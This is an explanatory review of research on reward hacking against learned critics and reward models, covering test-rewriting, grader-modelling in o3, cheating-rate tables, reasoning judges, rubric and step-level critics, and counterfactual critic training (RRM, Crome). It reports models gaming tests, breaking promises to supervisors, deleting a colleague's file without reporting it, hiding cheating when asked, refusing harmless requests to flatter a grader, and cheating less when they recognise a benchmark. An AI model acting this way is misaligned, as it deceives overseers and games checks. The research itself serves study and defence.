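The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target instead.

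The filter missed the cheats because it used the same flawed test as the training. A learned critic could cause the same problem if developers used it to select training examples, since its false positives would end up in the data.

The comparison is weaker for repairs. In *Countdown-Code*, a developer could keep a protected copy of the original problem and test and use it to check answers, which is essentially how the researchers measured the true reward. When a critic judges open-ended work, there is no protected copy of the right verdict to check against. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates exploits of an evaluator's blind spots from exploits of the environment, such as rewriting tests.

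### Adversarial networks and adversarial examples

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains a generator against a learned evaluator. The generator turns random noise into images, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates whether an image is generated or a real photograph. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and making the generator better at producing images that the discriminator mistakes for real photographs.

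A GAN's generator sometimes ends up producing only a few outputs that pass the discriminator, a failure known as mode collapse. The story-writing run in which nearly all the outputs began with the same line looks similar.

The analogy with GANs fails because the two kinds of training have different goals and different access to labels. GAN training succeeds when the discriminator can no longer tell generated images from real ones, but training a student against a critic has failed if the critic can no longer tell the student's wrong solutions from right ones. A discriminator can also keep learning without extra labelling, because the source of each image is already known. For a critic to keep learning, someone has to establish which of the new solutions are correct, and developers use a critic largely to avoid that work. Continuing to train the critic is therefore harder than the GAN analogy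 suggests.

Adversarial examples are a closer comparison in one respect. These are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong label. OpenAI warned in its account of the boat race that a neural network used to infer rewards could have adversarial examples, and so assign high reward to behaviour that serves no reasonable goal. The Sudoku critic that accepted most invalid grids with unfamiliar endings fits this warning.

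An attacker trying to fool a classifier searches differently from a generator trained with GRPO. The attacker usually starts from one input, looks for a small change that flips the verdict, and needs to succeed only once. It often has access to the classifier's internal calculations. GRPO gives the generator only scores, and it reinforces a mistake only if the generator already makes it and the critic accepts it often enough.

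Attackers also keep their changes small so that the correct label stays the same, whereas a generator can change a whole solution, including whether it is right. A critic could therefore be robust to imperceptible changes and still accept a solution with an ordinary arithmetic error.

### Does the generator model its evaluator?

A generator can exploit its critic without representing it. But some language models appear to represent what grades them, which could make their exploits more adaptable.

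*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes a 14-billion-parameter coding model trained against an incomplete set of tests that had three loopholes. The model's score on these tests rose to 0.86, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. On a sorting problem, the model first wrote a genuine solution. By step 40 it was submitting an object that counts as equal to anything, and treating this as valid in its written reasoning. By step 140 it was writing in its reasoning that the object did not sort anything but would still pass the tests.

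The researchers also showed successive versions of the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other models scored the replies. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting which solutions the tests would accept, and then at reasoning about exploits, all before cheating became frequent. These replies show what the model can work out when asked, which may be more than it considers while writing a solution.

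The researchers obtained stronger evidence by removing patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities, which reduced cheating but largely preserved coding accuracy. In another experiment, they switched the reward to the complete tests partway through training. Cheating fell, but the model could still reason about exploits when asked, and cheating returned quickly when the researchers restored the flawed tests.

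When the researchers closed some of the loopholes, the model also moved to the remaining ones. That alone doesn't show that it represented the tests, because ordinary reinforcement of existing habits can also produce a quick switch, as it probably did in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

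The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Setting the two authorities against each other matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users and developers like it too. The measure is a simple difference:

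grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete the task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In tests of harmless coding-style choices, the gap also tended to grow over training, though not equally on every task.

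The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and on one set of short programming tasks it identified the right authority each time. It also gave a larger gap, 86 points instead of 33, for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat. But the method has side effects. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

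Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. The companion article *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, which is reward hacking without any reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

Neither study trained a generator against a learned critic, so it is still unclear whether students commonly model such critics. If they do, retraining the critic may protect less than expected, because a generator that can infer the new critic's weaknesses doesn't have to find them by chance.

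### How often do current models cheat?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

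| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

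The test counts other behavior as cheating besides fooling an evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A low cheating rate on such tasks is weak evidence about whether a model learned to please a flawed critic during training, since a model can give a persuasive wrong answer without taking any unauthorized action.

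Rates of reward hacking also vary widely between tests. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

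Some models may cheat less because they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study done in a couple of days, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task. The rate fell to 7% when the researcher added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. On the researcher's own set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two have the same rate in Gray Swan's test.

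## Does a more capable critic stop the exploitation?

Generators exploit a critic's mistakes, so the obvious remedy is a critic that makes fewer of them. Developers can use a larger model, or one that reasons in writing before it grades. In the problem about the pictures, a critic that redid the addition would have found that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41 and rejected the answer 31.

The evidence on critic size is encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that quality held up longer under larger critics, although *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that exploitation persisted in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In the story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues found that increasing the critic's size kept helping even when the critic was larger than the generator. With a 4-billion-parameter generator, the best gold Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons,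 rose from 1,488 under a 4-billion-parameter critic to 1,719 under a 14-billion-parameter one.

Wang measured how deeply training exploits judges of different sizes. The measure compares the rise in a judge's false-positive rate with the largest rise possible:

depth of exploitation = (later false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge at first accepted 16% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter student, and later accepted 47%. The depth is (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.37. The table gives the results for the same student under judges from three families.

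| Judge family | Smaller judge | Depth | Larger judge | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.82 | 7 billion | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 0.83 | 8 billion | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.99 | 7 billion | 0.85 |

In every model family, the generator exploited the larger judge less. Family also mattered, since the three larger judges are about the same size but their results range from 0.37 to 0.85.

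The larger judges also did less damage. The student's accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems fell from 33% to 2% under the smallest OLMo judge, but was still 33% after training under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. However, no combination of student and judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. For the smallest student, this is weak evidence about the judges, because training on the answer key gave no detectable gain either. The 1.5-billion-parameter student improved with the answer key, but not detectably with any judge.

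### Critics that reason before they grade

Wang's judges answered yes or no without written reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that wrote out their reasoning with judges that did not. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to general user requests from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores.

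The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores. They then practised with GRPO, and earned a reward for each validly formatted score:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

The divisor is the largest possible squared error, 9². A judge that gave a 6 where the gold judge gave a 9 would earn 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89.

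Liu and colleagues used the finished judges to train three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the generators' responses to 1,000 held-out requests.

Generators trained with non-reasoning judges showed ordinary reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell sharply. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. A KL penalty didn't help, and neither did giving the training judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each request.

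When generators were trained with the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their gold scores rose together with their training scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these generators, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked, even though its scores had risen. It consistently refused harmless requests and added text aimed at the grader, which presented the refusal as the right response.

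The gold judge gave such outputs high scores even though its instructions already included rules against manipulation. Liu and colleagues tried several times to strengthen those instructions, but the judge still failed to detect the pattern.

The same generator also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, the generator won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. That placed it between DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), both much more capable models. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama generator, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, used a similar approach and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

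When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, the judges did not have this effect, and the generators went back to ordinary reward hacking. Shortening the judges' reasoning from about 980 tokens per verdict to about 43 also made reward hacking more severe.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective reasoning judge. However, a judge trained on that reasoning may also learn the gold judge's mistakes, so an output that misleads one would tend to mislead the other. The experiments don't show how much of the trained judge's apparent effectiveness comes from better judgement and how much from sharing those mistakes.

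### When the gold standard is another judge

A gold standard can reveal exploitation only if it rejects the bad outputs that the critic accepts. If it accepts them too, both scores rise and training appears to have worked. A stronger judge is therefore useful as a gold standard only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the critic's.

Zhou's arithmetic experiment had an answer key, so it shows how misleading a stronger judge can be. Zhou gave the generator's answers to a separate judge with 14 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the critic used in training. This judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers the generator gave before training and 77% of those it gave afterward. Combined with Zhou's figures for right answers, these rates mean that a developer who treated this judge's verdicts as correct would have seen the pass rate rise from about 65% to about 80%, while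 accuracy stayed near 20%.

Using a judge from another developer didn't solve the problem. Google's Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards.

Similarity between the critic and the gold standard might also explain why two studies disagree. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned with judges that gave only a verdict, and the verdict-only judges led to higher-rated stories in seven of eight settings. Liu and colleagues found the opposite. In each study, the kind of critic that did better worked the same way as the gold judge, which gave only a verdict in the study by Raychev and colleagues and reasoned in the one by Liu and colleagues.

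Raychev and colleagues themselves suggest that their gold judge and verdict-only judges may share preferences inherited from the original models. They had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42 of them, which is too close to half to settle the question. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including the task and the training method, so the explanation remains a guess.

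Answer keys and human readers don't depend on a judge's verdict in this way. Liu and colleagues found the exploitation by reading the outputs, after every automated score had missed it.

### Rubrics and the exploitation rate

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, gives the clearest evidence that a stronger critic helps. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator on the medical and scientific rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak critic and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the gold standard.

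They checked the generator every 25 steps and looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the critic now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the critic newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. Requiring all three to agree makes this a cautious estimate. But a critic with inconsistent verdicts will wrongly credit some new criteria even if the generator hasn't changed, so the rate's trend over training is more informative than its level.

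| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as critic | gpt-oss-120b as critic |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate during training, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate during training, science | rose from 63% to 75% | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

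By the end of training with the weak critic in medicine, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the newly credited criteria by weight. With larger generators of 14 billion or 32 billion parameters, this rejection rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark that uses rubrics written by physicians, followed the same pattern. The generator trained with the weak critic scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained with the strong critic was still improving at the final check.

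The strong critic gave about one seventh as many wrong credits, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Across all runs, 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, the critic treated something as stated when it was not, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted related content in place of the specific point required. The similar proportions suggest that the strong critic had the same weaknesses.

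The strong critic here is the same model that gave high scores to refusals in the study by Liu and colleagues. Perhaps the results differ because rubrics require specific content, which a refusal doesn't contain. The training may also have been too short. Liu and colleagues saw gold scores climb steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, although the amount of training per step differs between the two studies. The rubric study also had only one training run per combination of critic and subject, so its flat trends may not hold in every run.

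A better critic can't fix an incomplete rubric. In medicine, a panel of three models using the rubric preferred the answers of the generator trained with the strong critic to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained generator's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

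This is probably because of how the rubrics were written. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for checking for errors or unwanted content. A generator could therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it was wrong.

The strong critic still limited the loss in quality. On a seven-point scale, overall quality judged without the rubric fell by 0.95 points in medicine, compared with 2.26 under the weak critic, and by 0.31 points in science, compared with 1.65.

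### Critics that grade every step

Another way to strengthen a critic is to have it check each step of a solution. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such critics, called process reward models, for mathematics without answer keys. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote on each step supplied the labels. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on these labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter generator with GRPO.

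The generator earned high rewards in three ways without getting better at mathematics. In one, it attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The critic graded the added problem and gave full marks. The average reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues responded by giving a solution no reward unless it contained exactly one final answer and no text after it.

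Another was to pad solutions with extra steps. This happened when the reward included a share for correct steps:

reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict, where the final verdict is 1 or 0

A solution that reaches the wrong answer but has 8 correct steps out of 10 earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the generator splits the 8 correct steps into 28 smaller ones and leaves the two incorrect steps unchanged, the reward rises to 0.4 × 28/30, or about 0.37. In one example from the training, the solution to a problem grew from 19 steps to 39.

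With a different formula, the generator did the reverse and put everything into one step. That formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, so a correct step was worth 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution.

Rahman and colleagues link this collapse into one step to the lack of a penalty on the number of steps. Their main version avoids both step-count problems by leaving the step marks out of the reward. The critic still checks each step, but only its final verdict counts toward the reward, and the formatting rule applies.

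With this version, the generator averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.5% before reinforcement learning and 43.9% when trained with answer keys instead of the critic. The benchmarks were scored against answer keys, so the improvement doesn't depend on another judge.

A critic with better mathematical judgement might have noticed the unrelated problem, but it would not have stopped the padding, because the extra steps can all be correct and even a perfect critic would have to mark them that way. The mistake was in the hand-written formula that turned marks into rewards, much like the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners.

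### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually compare critics on a fixed set of labelled examples. In three of these studies, the critic that did better on such a test was not the one whose generator ended up with the higher gold score.

| Study | Better on the fixed test | Led to the higher gold score | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raychev and colleagues | Judges that reason, at every size | Verdict-only judges, in 7 of 8 settings | A larger judge |
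| Rahman and colleagues | Critic that marks steps without explaining (67.5 against 65.7) | Critic that explains each mark (47.4% against 44.1%) | Answer keys |
| Liu and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9) | 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, through misleading outputs | A larger judge |

The comparison by Rahman and colleagues is the most reliable of the three because it is based on answer keys. Raychev and colleagues found that even between two versions of the same judge, the one that agreed less often with the gold judge trained a better generator. That version was saved partway through the judge's training and agreed on 79.2% of test pairs, while the later version agreed on 82.3%.

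A critic's accuracy on a fixed test can be misleading, partly because the test contains outputs written before the generator's training began. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the critic grades only what the current generator produces. Those outputs may be very different from the ones in the test.

Accuracy is also an average over test outputs, while training pushes the generator toward the particular mistakes the critic makes. Suppose critic A judges 98% of test outputs correctly but accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 60% of the time. If one test output in a thousand is of that kind, this flaw adds only 0.06 percentage points to the critic's error rate. If training then makes half of all outputs that kind of wrong answer, critic A wrongly accepts 30% of the generator's outputs. Critic B, which judges only 93% of test outputs correctly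 but accepts that kind of answer 10% of the time, would wrongly accept 5%. Something similar probably happened in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, where the generator exploited the more accurate of two related judges more often.

Wrongly rejecting a good answer also lowers a critic's accuracy as much as wrongly accepting a bad one. Wrong rejections can slow learning, but only wrong acceptances directly reward bad answers.

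*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a critic's test accuracy and the performance of the generator trained on it, although critics with similar accuracy could produce generators that performed quite differently. It also found that the way accuracy is measured strongly affects how well it predicts the generator's performance.

Wang found a stronger relationship by measuring, before training, how often each judge scored the student's right answers above its wrong ones. Across 12 combinations of student and judge, exploitation tended to be shallower when the judge did better on this test (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). But two judges with almost the same score, 0.842 for Llama with 8 billion parameters and 0.844 for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion, ended with exploitation depths of 0.67 and 0.82 respectively.

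## How does counterfactual training of a critic work, and what has it achieved?

Counterfactual training teaches a critic which differences between answers should change its score. Suppose a user asks what causes the tides, and the answer is "The Moon's gravity is the main cause, and most coasts have two high tides a day." Changing only "gravity" to "magnetism" adds an error, so the critic should score that version lower than the original. It should give the original's score to a version that states the same facts in two bullet points.

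A critic often can't learn this from ordinary comparisons, because the better answer usually differs from the worse one in several ways. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the preferred responses are longer, so a critic could predict 80% of the labels just by measuring length. If length and quality always increased together, a critic couldn't learn from any amount of such data which of them the annotators cared about. The two rewrites of the answer about tides separate facts from style, so a critic that relies on style alone will get them wrong.

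In language tasks, the approach goes back to *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), which trained text classifiers on pairs of minimally different texts.

### The causal assumption

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, write the assumption behind the approach as a formula:

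true quality = f(question, causal attributes of the answer)

If two answers to the same question have the same causal attributes, they are equally good, however much their spurious attributes differ. The researchers also assume that the relationship between causal attributes and quality is stable. If other people wrote and labelled the answers, accuracy would still make an answer better, but the link between bullet points and quality might disappear.

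The assumption is about true quality, not about the annotators' labels, which may also reward flattery or confidence.

Whether an attribute is causal depends on the question. Srivastava and colleagues usually give formatting as an example of a spurious attribute. But for a prompt that asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, they list format and conciseness as causal, along with accuracy, completeness and clarity. A critic that ignored format everywhere would misjudge answers to that prompt.

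Attributes are also hard to change one at a time. For example, adding a missing fact makes an answer more complete but usually also longer.

### Three levels of evidence

Researchers have tested these critics in three ways, which differ in how hard they search for the critic's mistakes.

- **Benchmark accuracy** is the share of fixed answer pairs in which the critic prefers the better answer. The usual benchmark is RewardBench, which has four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning.
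- **Best-of-n selection** uses a separate measure to assess the outputs that the critic picks.
- **Full training** updates a generator repeatedly towards the critic's scores, while a gold standard measures whether its outputs get better.

Benchmark accuracy is the easiest to measure, but earlier comparisons of critics showed that it is a poor guide to how a critic will perform in training. Best-of-n selection tests the critic harder, but only on outputs that the generator already produces. At n = 32, the standard formula gives a KL divergence of just 2.5 nats. Only full training repeatedly rewards the generator for mistakes the critic accepts, which makes rare mistakes common.

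### RRM: borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues train their robust reward model (RRM) on new pairs of answers, made without rewriting any answers. For each prompt, they take answers from two other prompts in the same dataset and label the new pairs by two rules. An answer that belongs to the prompt beats one that doesn't, and if neither belongs, the pair is a tie.

Suppose the prompt about tides has two original answers, and we add two answers from a request for a pancake recipe and two from a question about tax. Each original answer beats all four borrowed ones, which gives eight pairs with a winner. The borrowed answers form six tied pairs with each other, so each original comparison yields 14 new ones.

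This weakens cues that have nothing to do with the prompt. Suppose the preferred pancake recipe uses bold type. It beats the four answers borrowed for its own prompt, but it is also borrowed for two other prompts and loses to both answers for each. Every answer therefore wins four of these comparisons and loses four. On average, bold type, length or a stock opening phrase doesn't help predict the winner, so the critic has to compare the answer with the prompt.

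The new pairs still allow some shortcuts. A critic could get all 14 new labels right by checking whether each answer is on topic and then preferring the longer of two on-topic answers. The new pairs also teach relevance rather than correctness, because a wrong answer about tides is still labeled better than a perfect pancake recipe.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues began with 700,000 human and synthetic comparisons. They added only new pairs that an ordinary critic misjudged by at least 0.2 in probability, which brought the total to 2.4 million. Their pairwise critic, a Gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters, read two answers together and gave the probability that one was better, instead of scoring each separately.

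Its RewardBench average rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from Chat-Hard, which rose from 51.54% to 65.57%. Safety also improved, but Reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced RRM with critics that score each answer separately, using 70,000 comparisons. With a critic of the same size, the average rose from 83.09% to 84.38%, but this time Reasoning improved by more than 8 percentage points and Safety fell by almost 9. With a 2-billion-parameter critic, the average didn't change and Safety fell by 14 points.

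RRM's labelling rules may explain the drop in Safety. If a prompt asks for something harmful, a refusal taken from another harmful prompt may be the best response available, but RRM still labels it as worse than a harmful answer written for that prompt. The reproduction also handled ties differently from the original, so the rules may not be the only cause.

The evidence from best-of-n selection is stronger. Liu, Xiong and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and can adjust the win rate for length. When the critic chose among 64 answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 40.5% with the ordinary critic and 62.8% with RRM. The answers RRM chose averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for those the ordinary critic chose.

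The researchers then trained generators with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair. The starting generator wrote five answers to each prompt, and the critic picked the best and worst for training. The generator trained with RRM had an adjusted win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the one trained with the ordinary critic. They scored 8.31 and 7.27 respectively on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark.

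The ties contributed little to this. Without them, the adjusted win rate was 51.7% and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher, at 8.44.

DPO is a milder test of the critic than reinforcement learning. The critic judged only answers from the starting generator, so the generator could not try new outputs on it during training. Language models also judge the answers on both benchmarks, and they may share some of the critic's preferences.

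In another test, the researchers planted a spurious attribute by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the same phrase to some candidates in best-of-n selection. RRM chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary critic did.

### Crome: rewriting answers one attribute at a time

Crome, short for causally robust reward modeling, is the method that Srivastava and colleagues developed, mostly at Google DeepMind. It trains critics on rewrites like the tides answer with "magnetism" in it. The researchers started from about 60,000 comparisons and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to produce new ones:

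1. Gemini reads a question and its answers, and lists five causal attributes, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. For each attribute, it writes an improved version of the rejected answer and a degraded version of the preferred one, with instructions to change as little else as possible.
3. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the version that is better on the chosen attribute wins.
4. Other pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, go with an unrelated question and count as ties.
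5. A filter keeps the pairs on which an ordinary critic is wrong or unsure.

The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original. No one has to list the spurious attributes. Gemini can make mistakes in its rewrites, and *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules to construct counterfactuals instead.

The training data includes ties because a rewrite often changes more than the chosen attribute. If Gemini removes a fact from the answer about tides, the answer becomes less complete but also shorter, and the critic might just learn to prefer longer answers. When the same two answers are paired with a question about boiling eggs, both are useless, so the pair is labelled a tie and training penalises the critic for preferring the longer one.

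As with RRM, a critic could fit these ties and still score longer answers higher among on-topic answers. Crome's other pairs make that harder, because in some of them the two answers differ in a fact but not in length.

For pairs with a winner, Crome keeps the ordinary training penalty, here called the preference loss. Ties have a loss of their own:

tie loss = −½ × [log sigmoid(margin) + log sigmoid(−margin)]

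| Reward margin | Preference loss | Tie loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 1.127 |

At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127 for preferring one answer and 2.127 for preferring the other, and the tie loss is the average of the two. Moving from a margin of 0 to 2 lowers the preference loss but raises the tie loss. Training therefore pushes the scores apart when one answer is better and together when the pair is a tie.

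The paper's equation has the wrong sign for ties. It subtracts the tie loss from the total, so a tied pair contributes −0.693 at a margin of 0 and −1.127 at a margin of 2. Minimising that total would push the scores of tied answers further apart. This is probably a misprint, because according to the accompanying text the term should bring the margin close to zero, and the reported results are hard to explain otherwise. Anyone implementing the method should add the tie loss instead.

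### How much better is a Crome critic?

The table gives accuracy for critics built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. reWordBench tests the same kind of judgement after changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from its published description because it had not been released.

| Critic type | Training | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
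|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 81.22% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% | 59.97% |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.54% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% | 64.68% |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.84% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% | 72.71% |
| Separate scores | Ordinary | 79.14% | 58.85% | 69.30% | 91.17% | 61.48% |
| Separate scores | RRM | 83.46% | 69.15% | 73.13% | 94.35% | 65.69% |
| Separate scores | Crome | 85.46% | 65.83% | 84.05% | 95.70% | 69.81% |

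Crome has the best average score for both types of critic, mainly because of its Safety scores. However, it scores lower than RRM on Chat-Hard in three of the six combinations of base model and critic type tested.

Some of Crome's advantage depends on the model that writes the counterfactuals. When the researchers replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 percentage points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Crome was still ahead, so the design of the pairs probably helps too.

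The pairwise Crome critic was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (74.02% against 74.55%) on held-out comparisons from the training dataset. A small loss would be expected if Crome had stopped using cues that work only in that dataset, but this difference is too small to show that it did.

Crome critics are still fragile. Srivastava and colleagues found that the pairwise Crome critic's accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, in relative terms, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. Much of Crome's lead on reWordBench therefore comes from its higher accuracy on RewardBench.

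In best-of-n selection, each critic picked one of n answers that Gemma-2-9B gave to each RewardBench prompt, and GPT-4 compared the critics' picks. At n = 32, Crome's pick won 45% of comparisons with the ordinary critic's, lost 22%, and tied the rest. The results against RRM were almost the same. Crome won about twice as often as it lost at every n from 4 to 32.

Another test used WildGuardTest, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how often the selected answer complied with a harmful request.

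| Answers to choose from | Ordinary critic | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome's choices were the safest at every n, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at a similar level. But all three critics chose harmful answers more often as n grew, with a slower increase for Crome. Full training would put much more optimization pressure on the critic than choosing among 32 answers does.

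### Which ties work best

Srivastava and colleagues also compared different ways of making the ties.

| Source of ties | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant questions | Puts two answers under an unrelated question | Tests the critic only on answers that are off topic |
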